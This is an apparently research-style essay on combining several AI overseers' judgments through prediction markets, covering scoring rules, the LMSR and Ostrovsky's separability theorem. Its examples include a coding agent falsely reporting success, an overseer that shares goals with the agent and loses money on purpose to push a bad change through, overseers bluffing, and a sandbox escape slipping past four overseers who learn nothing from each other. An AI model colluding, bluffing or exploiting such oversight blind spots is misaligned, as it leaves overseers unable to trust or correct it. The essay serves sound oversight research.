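# When Markets Can Aggregate What Several AI Overseers Know

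## Combining several AI overseers' judgments through a market

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable, or better informed, than the people who supervise them. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes two versions of the problem, which are giving systems an incentive to be honest during training and catching falsehoods and harmful actions once systems are in use. Many proposals use other AI systems as overseers to judge a system's output or behaviour. When several overseers judge the same piece of work, a prediction market is one way to combine their judgments into a single verdict. The overseers take turns revising a shared probability, and each earns more the closer it moves that probability to the truth.

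### One code change, three overseers

Suppose an AI coding agent has submitted a change to a payments service, and three overseers have to decide whether merging it is safe. The code overseer reads the changed lines and finds that the agent deleted a check on incoming data. The gateway overseer reads the configuration of the server in front of the payments service and finds that this server makes the same check. The log overseer reads the server logs and finds a clean trial run, but also some requests that reach the payments service without passing through the gateway.

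Together, these facts are alarming because unchecked data can now get in by the side route. Suppose an overseer with all the evidence would put the probability that the change is unsafe at 0.85. No overseer has all the evidence, but each starts from even odds and updates on what it has seen. The code overseer estimates 0.8, the gateway overseer 0.2 and the log overseer 0.45. The log overseer does not know that a check has disappeared, so it sees the side route as a minor oddity.

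In a majority vote, each overseer votes for the answer it thinks is more likely, and the answer with more votes wins. Here the overseers approve the change by two votes to one. The right answer depends on the side route, but the only overseer that knows about it votes for the wrong answer.

Averaging the three probabilities gives 0.48, about where the overseers would have been with no evidence. A probability doesn't show what evidence it is based on. If two overseers both say 0.8 because they read the same log line, the right combined answer is 0.8. If they found independent pieces of evidence, the odds multiply from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the right answer is 0.94. An averaging formula gives the same result in both cases because its inputs are the same two numbers. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, cites a theorem that a pooling formula with any two of three desirable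 properties must copy a single forecaster and ignore the rest. The properties are that the formula keeps events independent when every forecaster thinks they are independent, that it gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling, and that it gives the same result whether one drops an irrelevant variable before or after pooling.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) instead proposes a zero-sum contest in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the payments case, the debater for "unsafe" would point to the deleted check, its opponent would answer with the gateway, and the first debater would reply with the side route. The first debater can make that reply if it has read the logs,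 but nobody will make it if only a bystander has read them.

Letting the overseers talk to each other before voting may not be enough to bring out what each of them knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested discussion on 65 tasks in which the facts that all the agents share favour a wrong answer, and the facts that point to the right one are scattered among them. In one task, four agents choose an evacuation site; they share seven facts, and each has one more of its own, for example that a dam upstream is about to release water. Fifteen models of the Gemini 2.5 generation, since superseded, got 30.1% of the tasks right when the facts were split among agents who could discuss them, while single agents with all the facts got 80.7%. The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it,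 but they settled on what they had in common and did not ask what the others might know. Human groups had the same trouble on three of the tasks, getting 38.5% right after discussion against 60.4% with full information. A simple structured protocol for the conversation helped the models a good deal, so a market is not the only possible remedy, but a market also pays agents for bringing out the missing fact.

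### Scoring rules and the shared forecast

The payment is based on a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability it stated and what then happened. Paying the forecaster the probability it gave to the true outcome encourages it to exaggerate its confidence. An overseer that believes an outcome has probability 0.8 expects a payment of 0.68 if it reports 0.8 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.8 if it reports 1, so it will report 1.

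A proper scoring rule removes this temptation: a forecaster expects to earn most by stating its true belief. The logarithmic rule is the one that matters most here. In the notation of Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, it pays

$$s_i(r) = a_i + b\ln r_i$$

when outcome *i* occurs, where $r_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome and *a* and *b* are constants, with *b* positive. To see why honesty is the best policy, take *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 and let an overseer believe that the change is unsafe with probability *p*. If it reports *r*, it expects

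$$p\ln r + (1-p)\ln(1-r).$$

The slope of this expression in *r* is $p/r - (1-p)/(1-r)$, which is positive below *r* = *p*, zero at *r* = *p*, and negative above it. Any other report therefore lowers the overseer's expected payment. The argument assumes that the overseer is risk-neutral, meaning it cares about its expected payment and not about how much the payment varies.

One could pay each overseer separately by such a rule, but that would leave three forecasts and the old problem of combining them. Hanson's solution, the market scoring rule, keeps a single public forecast that any overseer may replace. Whoever replaces it receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one:

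$$\text{payment} = s_i(r_{\text{new}}) - s_i(r_{\text{old}}).$$

Hanson describes a market scoring rule as a scoring rule that forecasters share by taking turns. It is an ordinary scoring rule when there is one forecaster and behaves like a market when there are many.

In the payments case, the operator (the person or company running the market) opens the forecast at 0.5. The code overseer moves it to 0.8, which earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the change turns out to be unsafe and loses 0.92 if it turns out to be safe, since ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The gateway overseer knows that the code overseer was reading the code, so it can infer from the rise that something important is missing there. It also knows that the gateway repeats the check, so it lowers the forecast to 0.3. The log overseer has seen both moves. If it can work out that a deleted check explains the rise and the gateway explains the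 fall, it can tell that the side route matters, and it moves the forecast to 0.85.

| Overseer | Move | Payment if unsafe | Payment if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| Gateway | 0.8 to 0.3 | −0.98 | +1.25 |
| Log | 0.3 to 0.85 | +1.04 | −1.54 |
| All three | 0.5 to 0.85 | +0.53 | −1.20 |

(The figures are rounded, so the last column is off by 0.01.)

The total in the bottom row depends only on the opening and final forecasts. The score for each forecast in between is added to its author's total and subtracted from the next overseer's, so it cancels. After the first two moves, the total is ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 if the change is unsafe and ln(0.7/0.5) = +0.34 if it is safe, the same as one overseer would have received for moving straight from 0.5 to 0.3. The operator therefore pays nothing extra for the same final forecast when it adds overseers or lets them trade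 more often.

It also follows that the operator can lose at most ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, which it pays when the final forecast gives probability 1 to the true outcome. If the final forecast gives the true outcome a lower probability than the opening forecast did, the overseers as a group pay the operator. The gateway overseer loses 0.98 if the change is unsafe, even though it reported honestly and its evidence was sound, so its payment makes sense only as an average over many cases.

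A market scoring rule, like an ordinary scoring rule, makes honest reporting the best strategy, at least for a myopic trader, one that maximises its payment from the current trade and ignores later ones. The old forecast is already fixed, so the overseer cannot change the score it has to pay and does best by maximising the score it expects to receive. The code overseer expects 0.19 from moving the forecast to its true belief of 0.8, compared with 0.14 from stopping at 0.65 and 0.05 from overshooting to 0.95. An overseer that expects to trade again may gain by bluffing, that is, by misleading the others and correcting the price afterwards.

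### The LMSR as a market maker

With the logarithmic rule, the mechanism is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that it is equivalent to an automated market maker, a program that will always quote a price and trade at it. The program sells two kinds of share. One pays 1 if the change is unsafe and the other pays 1 if it is safe. If traders have bought $q_1$ of the "unsafe" shares and $q_0$ of the "safe" ones, the price of an "unsafe" share is

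$$p = \frac{e^{q_1/b}}{e^{q_1/b} + e^{q_0/b}}$$

and this price is the current forecast. It rises as traders buy, so a large purchase costs more per share than a small one. The total bill for a trade is the change it makes in the cost function

$$C = b\ln\left(e^{q_1/b} + e^{q_0/b}\right).$$

The code overseer's move shows that the two descriptions agree, because trading shares produces the same payments as in the table. With *b* = 1 and no shares sold, the price is 0.5. To raise it to 0.8, the overseer must buy ln 4 = 1.39 "unsafe" shares, which cost ln 5 − ln 2 = 0.92. If the change is unsafe, the shares pay out 1.39, for a profit of 0.47. If it is safe, they pay nothing and the overseer loses 0.92.

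The constant *b* sets the scale of trades and payments. With *b* = 100, the same move takes 139 shares and every payment is a hundred times larger. The operator's maximum loss also grows a hundredfold, since it is *b* ln *m* for a question with *m* possible answers and an even opening forecast. When *b* is small, a few shares can swing the price, but when it is large, even heavy buying barely moves it. Chen and Pennock call choosing *b* "more art than science".

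The operator can also choose the market's opening price. Hanson shows that the operator minimises its expected cost by setting this price to its own probability estimate. Suppose one change in ten is unsafe and the overseers always end up certain of the truth. A market that opens at 0.5 then costs the operator 0.69 per change, while one that opens at 0.1 costs 0.33 on average. However, opening at 0.1 raises the cost of an unsafe change from 0.69 to 2.30.

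### Why somebody has to fund the market

An operator may not be able to save this money by letting the overseers bet against each other, with one's gain always another's loss, because rational traders will not bet when new private information is their only reason to. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved this no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. It covers traders who do not seek out risk, who agree on how to interpret evidence, and whose starting positions leave nothing to gain from further trade. If, after these traders receive private information, it is common knowledge that everybody finds a proposed trade acceptable (everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on), nobody expects to gain from the trade. Traders who are strictly averse to risk do not trade at all.

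The reason is that willingness to take the other side of a bet is itself evidence. In an example from the paper, two agents, here called Ann and Bob, consider an even one-dollar bet. There are five possible situations, numbered 1 to 5, and each agent can only partly narrow them down. In situation 3, Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, and each estimates a two-thirds chance of winning. Naive agents would both accept. But Bob can recognise situation 1, and he would refuse the bet there because Ann would probably win. So if Ann knows only that it is 1 or 2 and Bob accepts, it must be 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse too. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse when he knows only that it is 4 or 5. So when Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4 and Bob accepts, she can infer that it is 3, where each of them wins half the time. Neither has the advantage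 they thought they had, and even the slightest dislike of risk is enough to stop the bet.

The log overseer would have the same problem. If it offered to buy "unsafe" shares from the gateway overseer at 0.3, the gateway overseer would infer that it had missed something. Trade still happens in human markets, despite the theorem, because many people trade for bad reasons or for fun, and informed traders profit from them. A panel of AI overseers has no such uninformed traders unless someone adds them.

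Under the market scoring rule the operator supplies the profit instead. An overseer that moves the forecast from *q* to its true belief *p* expects to earn

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is positive whenever *p* and *q* differ. By its own lights at the time of trading, the code overseer expects 0.19, the gateway overseer 0.58 and the log overseer 0.65. The reward grows with how far an overseer's information changes the forecast. It depends on the order too: an overseer that arrives with a fact already reflected in the price earns nothing for it.

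### Why the forecasts should converge

A subsidy gives each overseer a reason to share its judgment, but whether the overseers end up agreeing is a separate question. In a classic result, Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start from the same prior (the same probabilities before either sees any evidence), and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

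Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they announce these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. Inferring the tosses is harder if neither knows how many times the other has tossed, because 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. They may then need several rounds of announcements, each revealing a little more.

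Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that such an exchange of probabilities does reach agreement when each party has only finitely many possible observations. But for any number of steps, there is a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then agree. An operator that stopped a market because the forecast had stopped changing could therefore be stopping it too soon.

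The overseers may also agree on a different number from the one they would have reached by showing each other their evidence, which is more worrying for oversight. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, in the sense that a prior drawn at random avoids them with probability 1. But real questions often have a logical structure that a random prior would not have, so the result is only partly reassuring. Full revelation, where the price reaches the value that all the pooled information would give, therefore requires more than agreement. It depends on a property of the security called separability.

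The market scoring rule turns this exchange of announcements into a game with payments. Ostrovsky (2012) explains the connection in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*. The older models assume that everybody announces their beliefs truthfully, but in the market each announcement is a trade, and a trader may have strategic reasons to misstate their beliefs.

### From traders to overseers

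The economics carries over to oversight almost term by term.

| In the market | In oversight |
|---|---|
| Trader | An AI overseer |
| Security | The question, written as a payoff: 1 if the output is unsafe, 0 if it is safe |
| Private signal | The files, logs or test results an overseer has seen, or a flaw it has noticed |
| Common prior | A shared view of how often such work is unsafe and what each kind of evidence implies |
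| Price | The current joint verdict |
| Settlement | The fixing of the true answer, by an audit, a test or an incident |
| Money | Reward in training |
| Subsidy | The total reward the operator is prepared to give out |

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, treat pricing information and overseeing AI as the same problem. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth without already having it, and a human evaluator cannot reliably grade a model that knows more than the evaluator does. Proper scoring rules solve the pricing problem when the true answer is eventually revealed. Otherwise, the price has to come from a person's judgment, which is limited by what that person knows.

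The LMSR has practical advantages for language models. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran markets with language models as traders and noted that an ordinary exchange suits them badly, because a trader has to post an offer and wait for somebody to take it. With an automated market maker such as the LMSR, the model can read the price and trade immediately.

Most applications to oversight are still proposals or prototypes. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes an LMSR for combining several detectors of prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model's instructions). The existing tool takes the most confident detector's score and adds a bonus. This method counts correlated warnings twice and ignores how reliable each detector has been. The market version had not been built when the paper came out, partly because it needs correctly labelled cases to settle bets.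 *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) implemented a form of market making between language models as an alternative to having a judge decide.

Deployed systems already divide the search for problems among several agents, but without a market. In Anthropic's *Code Review*, a service that checks proposed code changes, agents search in parallel for different classes of bug. A further step tests their findings against how the code behaves, and the service then removes duplicates and ranks the rest. It neither approves nor blocks a change. Because the service pools findings that an agent can state as a bug, it would probably miss the side route in the payments case, which is not a bug on its own.

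While an overseer is in training, reward works much as money does, because training pushes the overseer toward whatever earns more reward. After training, reward no longer affects it directly. How far it still trades as if reward mattered depends on the habits it learned in training and on its instructions.

The rest of the mapping depends on several assumptions, all of which the payments case uses. The log overseer could learn from the price only because it knew what the other overseers had been looking at and how they would interpret it. In economic terms, the overseers share a prior and know the information structure, meaning who can observe what and how likely each combination of observations is. Two different language models may not share a prior. Even if they do, the log overseer still has to correctly infer a deleted check and a gateway from a rise and a fall in the price, which is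 difficult.

The example also assumes that each overseer trades on its full belief immediately, without planning for later trades, and reads its material regardless of the effort. It assumes that no overseer has its own reasons for wanting the change merged. An overseer that shares goals with the coding agent might accept a loss in the market to get a bad change through. Finally, the example assumes that each overseer has something different to contribute. Three copies of one model reading the same file could all make the same mistake, and no payment rule can get them to reveal a fact that none of them has noticed.

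Finally, there was a true answer to pay out on. For a code change, an incident or a thorough audit might supply one. But if the operator blocks the change because the market's forecast is 0.85, the code never runs, so the incident that would have settled the question never happens.

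## When prices must reveal everything the overseers know

Whether a market reveals everything its overseers know depends on the question it prices and on what each overseer can observe. Ostrovsky worked out the exact condition. For some questions, the price must eventually match the estimate that the overseers' pooled information would give, even if every overseer trades strategically. For others, it can settle at a different value, and the simplest example needs only two overseers.

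### A price that never moves

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to tidy up two programs, a client and a server, which exchange messages in an agreed format. The agent may have changed the format in one program, both, or neither. The service breaks if it changed exactly one and still works otherwise. One overseer reads only the client's code and another reads only the server's. The security pays 1 if the agent changed the format in exactly one program and 0 otherwise. Both overseers initially consider the four possible states equally likely.

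| | Server unchanged | Server changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Client unchanged** | 0 | 1 |
| **Client changed** | 1 | 0 |

The client overseer learns which row is the true one. Each row contains one 0 and one 1, so its estimate is 0.5 in either case. The server overseer learns the column, and its estimate is also always 0.5. If the market opens at 0.5, the client overseer leaves the price alone because it would expect to lose money by moving it. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, an overseer that believes 0.5 and moves the price to 0.6 expects to lose 0.02. The server overseer can infer nothing from the unchanged price, because the client overseer would have done the same in either row, so it leaves the price alone too. The price therefore stays at 0.5 forever, although the two overseers could settle the question by telling each other what they learned.

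Ostrovsky's own example, which goes back to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, has the same structure, with a payoff that depends on whether two bits match. Both overseers report exactly what they believe, but their reports carry no information, so strategic behaviour does not cause the failure.

### The definition of a separable security

To say which securities can get stuck like this, let Ω be the finite set of possible states and $X(\omega)$ be what the security pays in state ω. Let $\Pi_i(\omega)$ be the set of states that overseer *i* considers possible when the true state is ω. For the client overseer, this set is a row of the table. Ostrovsky assumes that the overseers' combined observations always identify the state.

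The security *X* is non-separable if there is a probability distribution *P* over the states and a number *v* such that

1. *P* gives positive probability to at least one state in which $X(\omega) \neq v$, and
2. for every overseer *i* and every state ω with $P(\omega) > 0$,

$$E_P[X \mid \Pi_i(\omega)] = v.$$

If no such *P* and *v* exist, the security is separable. If a security is non-separable, there is a situation in which everyone will agree on *v*, whatever they have seen, even though the true value may differ. In the client and server case, *P* gives each state a probability of 1/4 and *v* is 0.5.

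The definition covers every possible *P*, including ones that the overseers do not start from. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) explains that traders may start with a different prior and, after several rounds of learning from each other, reach one where they are stuck. Suppose there is an even chance that the operator told the agent to leave both programs alone, and that the agent obeyed if so. A third overseer has read the instructions. If they left the agent free to change the programs, this overseer moves the price from 0.25 to 0.5. The other two overseers are then in the situation described by the four-state table, and the price stays at 0.5.

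Separability also depends on the information structure. If one overseer can read both programs, its estimate is always 0 or 1, so no *P* and *v* can meet both conditions and the same question becomes separable. An operator can sometimes fix a stuck market by giving one overseer more to read, but this doesn't help if the material is too much for any single overseer.

### Ostrovsky's theorem

In the game Ostrovsky analyses, the traders revise the forecast in a fixed order that repeats endlessly, and everyone sees every forecast. The trades come closer and closer together, so that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The operator then learns the true value and pays each trader by the market scoring rule. The operator may discount later trades by multiplying the payment for the *k*th revision by $\beta^k$, where $0 < \beta \le 1$. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no trader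 can raise its expected total payment by changing only its own strategy.

The theorem has two parts:

- If the security is separable, the price converges in probability to $X(\omega)$ in every Nash equilibrium. This holds for any common prior, any opening price, any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which the true belief is the only best report) and any β in the permitted range.
- If the security is non-separable, there is a prior for which the market has an equilibrium without full revelation, whatever the scoring rule, opening price and discount factor.

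Convergence in probability means that, for any margin of error, the chance that the price is off by more than that margin shrinks to zero as trading goes on. If the overseers would still be uncertain after pooling everything they know, the price converges to the pooled probability, such as the 0.85 in the payments case.

The second part shows only that a market on a non-separable question fails under at least one prior, in at least one equilibrium. The proof is easy, using the *P* and *v* from the definition and having every trader always forecast *v*. Nobody learns anything, so nobody has a reason to forecast anything else.

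Economists studied separability before the theorem existed, first in competitive markets, where each trader ignores its own effect on the price. DeMarzo and Skiadas (1998), in *Aggregation, Determinacy, and Informational Efficiency for a Class of Economies*, found the conditions under which a class of such markets has equilibria that reveal only part of what the traders know. DeMarzo and Skiadas (1999), in *On the uniqueness of fully informative rational expectations equilibria*, characterised when an estimate that is common knowledge must equal the one that full communication would produce. A panel of three overseers differs from these markets because every trade moves the price and reveals information. According to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), formal progress on strategic traders was very slow until Ostrovsky's result. Earlier papers relied on the logarithmic rule and on special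 assumptions about how the traders' signals were related.

### Why the price cannot stay wrong

The proof of the first part follows an imaginary outside observer who shares the traders' prior, knows their strategies and sees every forecast, but has no evidence of its own. After each trade, the observer updates its probability for each state. These probabilities form a martingale, so the observer's best guess of its next probability is its current one. If it expected to be more confident after the next trade, it should already be more confident now. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 has to converge, so the observer's beliefs eventually settle.

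Suppose the traders settle on a distribution *r* that still leaves the security's value uncertain, and let *x* be the expected value under *r*. Because the security is separable, at least one trader has an expectation that differs from *x* in some state. That trader's possible expectations average out to *x*, so at least one is above *x* and at least one is below. The current price is always at least as far from one of these expectations as *x* is. The trader can therefore expect a single revision to earn at least some positive amount that does not depend on the price.

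Suppose two overseers each have an independent even chance of finding a fatal flaw, and the security pays 1 if either finds one. The observer values the security at 0.75. The first overseer's estimate is 1 if it has found a flaw and 0.5 if it has not. Under the logarithmic rule, its expected profit from one revision, averaged over the two cases, is 0.22 when the price is 0.75 and higher at any other price. In the client and server case, the corresponding profit at a price of 0.5 is zero.

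If the observer's beliefs stay near *r* with positive probability, this opportunity keeps coming back, so some trader has infinitely many turns at which it could expect to gain more than a fixed amount η. This is impossible in equilibrium. Without discounting, each trader's expected total payment is finite, so the amount it expects to earn from its remaining trades shrinks towards zero as the market goes on. At one of these turns, that amount eventually falls below η. The trader would then do better to collect η immediately and never move the price again, since it loses no money by leaving the price alone. Its strategy was therefore not its best one, which contradicts equilibrium. With discounting, Ostrovsky gets a similar contradiction by adding up the traders' expected future payments, suitably rescaled, from every round. That total must be finite, but it would be infinite if the available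 profit did not shrink towards zero.

So the observer must end up certain of the security's value. Since it started from the correct prior, it has no chance of becoming certain of a wrong value. If the price differed from the observer's belief, even someone with no evidence could profit by correcting it, and the same argument would apply.

The proof depends only on what happens when every trader follows the equilibrium. As Ostrovsky points out, the result therefore still holds if traders are wrong about how others would react to moves that nobody makes in equilibrium. This helps with AI overseers, which would have little experience of such moves from training. They do still need to notice and take any available profit, however small.

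### A test for separability

Using the definition directly would mean searching through every possible distribution. Ostrovsky gives an easier test, which comes from DeMarzo and Skiadas. A security is separable if and only if, for every number *v*, one can choose a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each thing that each overseer might see, so that

$$\bigl(X(\omega) - v\bigr)\sum_i \lambda_i\bigl(\Pi_i(\omega)\bigr) > 0$$

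in every state where $X(\omega) \neq v$. One can think of the multipliers as points. The overseers' points must add up to a positive number whenever the security is worth more than *v*, and to a negative number whenever it is worth less.

To see why passing the test is enough, suppose that suitable points exist but that, under some *P*, every overseer is stuck at *v*. Whatever an overseer has seen, its expectation of *X* − *v* is zero, so *X* − *v* times its points averages zero, and so does the sum of these products over all the overseers. But the test makes this sum positive in every state where *X* differs from *v*, and *P* gives at least one such state a positive probability, so the average must be positive, which is a contradiction. In the other direction, Ostrovsky uses a theorem of linear algebra to show that if no suitable points exist, some distribution leaves every overseer stuck.

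A security on whether any of three overseers has found a fatal flaw is separable. For *v* from 0 to 1, each overseer can get 3 points if it has found a flaw and −1 if it has not. The total is then −3 if nobody has found one and at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 if anyone has, so the signs are right. For *v* below 0, every overseer can get a positive number of points, and for *v* above 1, a negative number.

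The client and server question fails at *v* = 0.5. The points would have to add up to more than zero in both states where the service breaks and less than zero in both states where it works. But the two broken states together use each of the four point values (client changed, client unchanged, server changed, server unchanged) exactly once, and so do the two working states. Both pairs therefore have the same combined total, which cannot be both positive and negative.

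### Which oversight questions pass

The table applies the test to some questions an operator might ask, assuming that each overseer sees exactly one of the relevant facts.

| Question | Form | Separable? |
|---|---|---|
| Has any overseer found a fatal flaw? | Maximum | Yes |
| Did every overseer's check pass? | Minimum | Yes |
| Have at least two of three overseers found a problem? | Median | Yes |
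| Does the total evidence exceed a threshold? | Increasing function of a sum | Yes |
| Did the agent report success although the tests failed? | Pays in one state only | Yes |
| Did the agent alter exactly one of two parts? | Mismatch between two facts | No |
| Have both safeguards failed on at least one of two escape routes? | Two alternatives, each needing two facts | No |

Ostrovsky shows that a security passes if each overseer's signal can be expressed as a number and the security's value always equals the signal at a fixed rank, such as the highest or the lowest. This includes any security that pays in exactly one state. Each overseer's signal can be 1 if what it sees fits that state and 0 if it does not, so the payoff equals the lowest signal.

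The wording of a question can therefore decide whether the market is guaranteed to work. Suppose one overseer reads a coding agent's report and another reads the test results. "Did the agent report success although the tests failed?" pays in one state out of four, so the guarantee holds. "Does the report disagree with the test results?" also pays when the agent reports failure although the tests passed. This gives it the same structure as the client and server question, so the guarantee does not hold. An operator worried only about false claims of success should ask the first, narrower question.

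Another large family consists of securities whose value rises with the sum of the overseers' signals. A simplified version of the payments case belongs here. In it, the change is unsafe exactly when the agent has deleted the check and either the gateway does not repeat it or requests can bypass the gateway. The deleted check scores 2, a gateway that does not repeat it scores 1, and a way to bypass the gateway scores 1. The change is unsafe when the total is 3 or more, so the question is separable, even though the log overseer's fact looks harmless by itself.

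The theorem also guarantees full revelation, whatever the question is about, when the overseers' pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. Each piece then multiplies the odds by some factor, so pooling the evidence adds the logarithms of those factors. The pooled probability is therefore an increasing function of a sum.

Suppose each trader knows one yes-or-no fact and the market question is also yes or no. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues proved in *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (2004) that the price is then certain to reach the truth under every prior if and only if the answer is a weighted threshold function. In such a function, each fact has a weight, and the answer is yes when the total weight of the true facts reaches some level. Their model assumes that traders bid honestly and that the price is the average of the bids, but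 they note that the result carries over to market scoring rules.

The proof also shows how aggregation can fail for functions that are not weighted threshold functions. Each combination of facts can be represented as a corner of a cube (with more dimensions if there are more than three facts). In a weighted threshold function, a flat cut can separate all the "yes" corners from all the "no" corners. If no cut can do this, one can construct a prior under which each fact is equally likely to be true whether the answer is yes or no. Each trader's own fact then gives the trader no information about the answer, although the facts together determine it.

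It would be natural to expect a question to be safe if every additional piece of bad news makes the answer worse. Ostrovsky notes that this is true with two traders but can fail with more. The last row of the table is an example. An agent runs in a sandbox with two possible escape routes, A and B. Two safeguards block each route, and the agent can get out if both safeguards on the same route have failed. Four overseers inspect one safeguard each. Suppose they have narrowed things down to four equally likely cases:

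| Failed safeguards | Can the agent get out? |
|---|---|
| Both on route A | Yes |
| Both on route B | Yes |
| The first on each route | No |
| The second on each route | No |

If the overseer that inspects the first safeguard on route A finds that it has failed, the first and third cases remain; if it finds the safeguard intact, the second and fourth remain. Either way, the agent can get out in one of the two remaining cases. The other three overseers are in the same position, so all four report 0.5 and learn nothing from each other. Developers often protect systems with several layers of this kind, so an operator could easily ask such a question without noticing the problem.

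### Splitting a question into several securities

An operator who has a non-separable question can often fix the problem by adding another security. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) illustrates this with a presidential election. A caucus-goer in Iowa knows whether a candidate will win the state's caucus. An analyst in Washington knows whether the candidate needs to win or lose there to be elected, but not which will happen. Both value a security on the election at 0.5, so its price stays there. If the operator adds a security on the Iowa result, the caucus-goer trades it, and the analyst learns the result from its price and can then trade the election security.

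In the client and server case, the operator could add a security that pays 1 if the agent changed the client. If the new security opens at 0.5, the client overseer can move it to 0 or 1 and earn 0.69. The server overseer then knows both facts, so it can move the original security to 0 or 1 and earn another 0.69. The operator pays 1.39 in total, whereas the original market alone would have cost nothing but given the operator no information.

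Chen and colleagues extend the definition of separability to a set of securities by replacing the single number *v* with a list of prices, one for each security. Ostrovsky's theorem then holds for the whole set. The client and server pair meets this definition. The client overseer always knows what the added security is worth, so the two overseers can agree on its price only if the server overseer also knows, which lets the server overseer work out the answer to the original question. Chen and colleagues also construct two securities that are non-separable individually but separable together, so an operator has to test the set as a whole.

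A security that always pays 1 will always have the right price, but nobody will learn anything from it. Chen and colleagues therefore call a set of securities informative about an event if it is separable and its final prices determine the probability of that event.

Guaranteeing this can take many securities. If the operator does not know what each overseer can observe, only a complete market is certain to be informative about every event, and it needs roughly one security per state. Even for a single event, the number of independent securities must be at least one less than the number of states in which the event happens or the number in which it does not, whichever is smaller. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states. If the output is unsafe in half of them, the operator would need at least 511 independent securities to be sure of learning whether it is unsafe under any information structure.

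If the operator does know the information structure, a single security is enough. The operator assigns each possible observation its own power of ten, and the security pays the sum for the observations actually made. For example, "client unchanged" could be worth 1, "client changed" 10, "server unchanged" 100 and "server changed" 1,000. A final price of 110 would mean that the agent changed the client and left the server alone. Since the payoff is a sum, the security is separable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strange thing to trade. The operator would also have to establish both facts anyway to settle it.

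A more practical approach is to choose a few natural securities from a list. The operator does not need the smallest informative set, which is NP-hard to find, meaning that no fast general method is known. The bigger difficulty is that somebody has to put the right facts on the list. In the payments case, an operator who had never thought of a side route would not have created a security for it. Chen and colleagues mention letting traders post comments explaining their predictions as a possibility for future work. Language models could easily do this, and the log overseer could then mention the side route even if no security covered it.

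### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes the limit of unlimited trading. It doesn't give a rate of convergence, so an operator can't use it to work out how close the price will be to the truth after ten rounds, or after a thousand. Ostrovsky also studies markets with a fixed number of rounds, but in a model of a stock market with uninformed traders. With one strategic trader, the final price in that model gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of rounds grows. With several strategic traders and a separable security, the proof needs an extra assumption, roughly that no trader's activity keeps pushing prices far from the truth. Whether the result holds without that assumption is an open question.

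More is known about myopic traders, who do not think ahead. Chen and colleagues show that they reach full revelation in a finite number of rounds if the securities are separable. In the market that Feigenbaum and colleagues studied, where everybody bids honestly and at the same time, *n* yes-or-no facts take at most *n* rounds. Each price is an average of bids, and each bid depends on one unknown fact, so every new price gives the traders one more equation about the facts. Some questions need at least *n*/2 rounds. One such question is whether adding two binary numbers produces a carry out of the highest digit, when each trader holds one digit. Under a suitable prior, the traders with the lower digits have nothing to contribute until the price has revealed the higher ones. These limits do not apply to strategic overseers, which may gain by delaying or bluffing.

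A result about every equilibrium is also of little use if no equilibrium exists. Ostrovsky could not prove that the market scoring rule game without discounting always has one, even when traders must choose their forecasts from a finite list. With discounting and a finite list, an equilibrium does exist, and the price ends up close to the truth if the list is fine enough. An operator can arrange both conditions, for example by paying less for later trades and accepting only forecasts in whole percentages.

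For non-separable questions, the theorem's bad prior may be a rare coincidence. The client and server market got stuck because the probabilities were exactly equal. Ostrovsky, crediting an anonymous referee, shows that a generic prior, one without such coincidences, leads to full revelation even for non-separable securities if the traders use pure strategies, meaning that they never choose at random. With pure strategies, each trade can only rule states out, and since there are finitely many states, this must eventually stop. If several states are still possible at that point, some trader can tell them apart better than the outside observer can. Under a generic prior, different sets of states have different expected values, so this trader's estimate depends on what it has seen. The trader then has a lasting opportunity for profit, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

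I would not expect this to rescue many real markets.

 

Suppose the chance that the agent changed each program is 0.51 instead of 0.5. The client overseer's estimate is now 0.49 if the agent changed the client and 0.51 if it did not. Moving the price from 0.5 to its estimate earns the client overseer 0.0002 on average, and the server overseer has to treat a shift of one percentage point as proof of what is in the client. If it does, it earns nearly all of the 0.69 on offer, which gives the client overseer a reason to wait. Random variation of a few points in the overseers' estimates would hide the signal. The result also doesn't cover traders who randomise, as a language model does when it samples its answers, and Ostrovsky leaves that case open.

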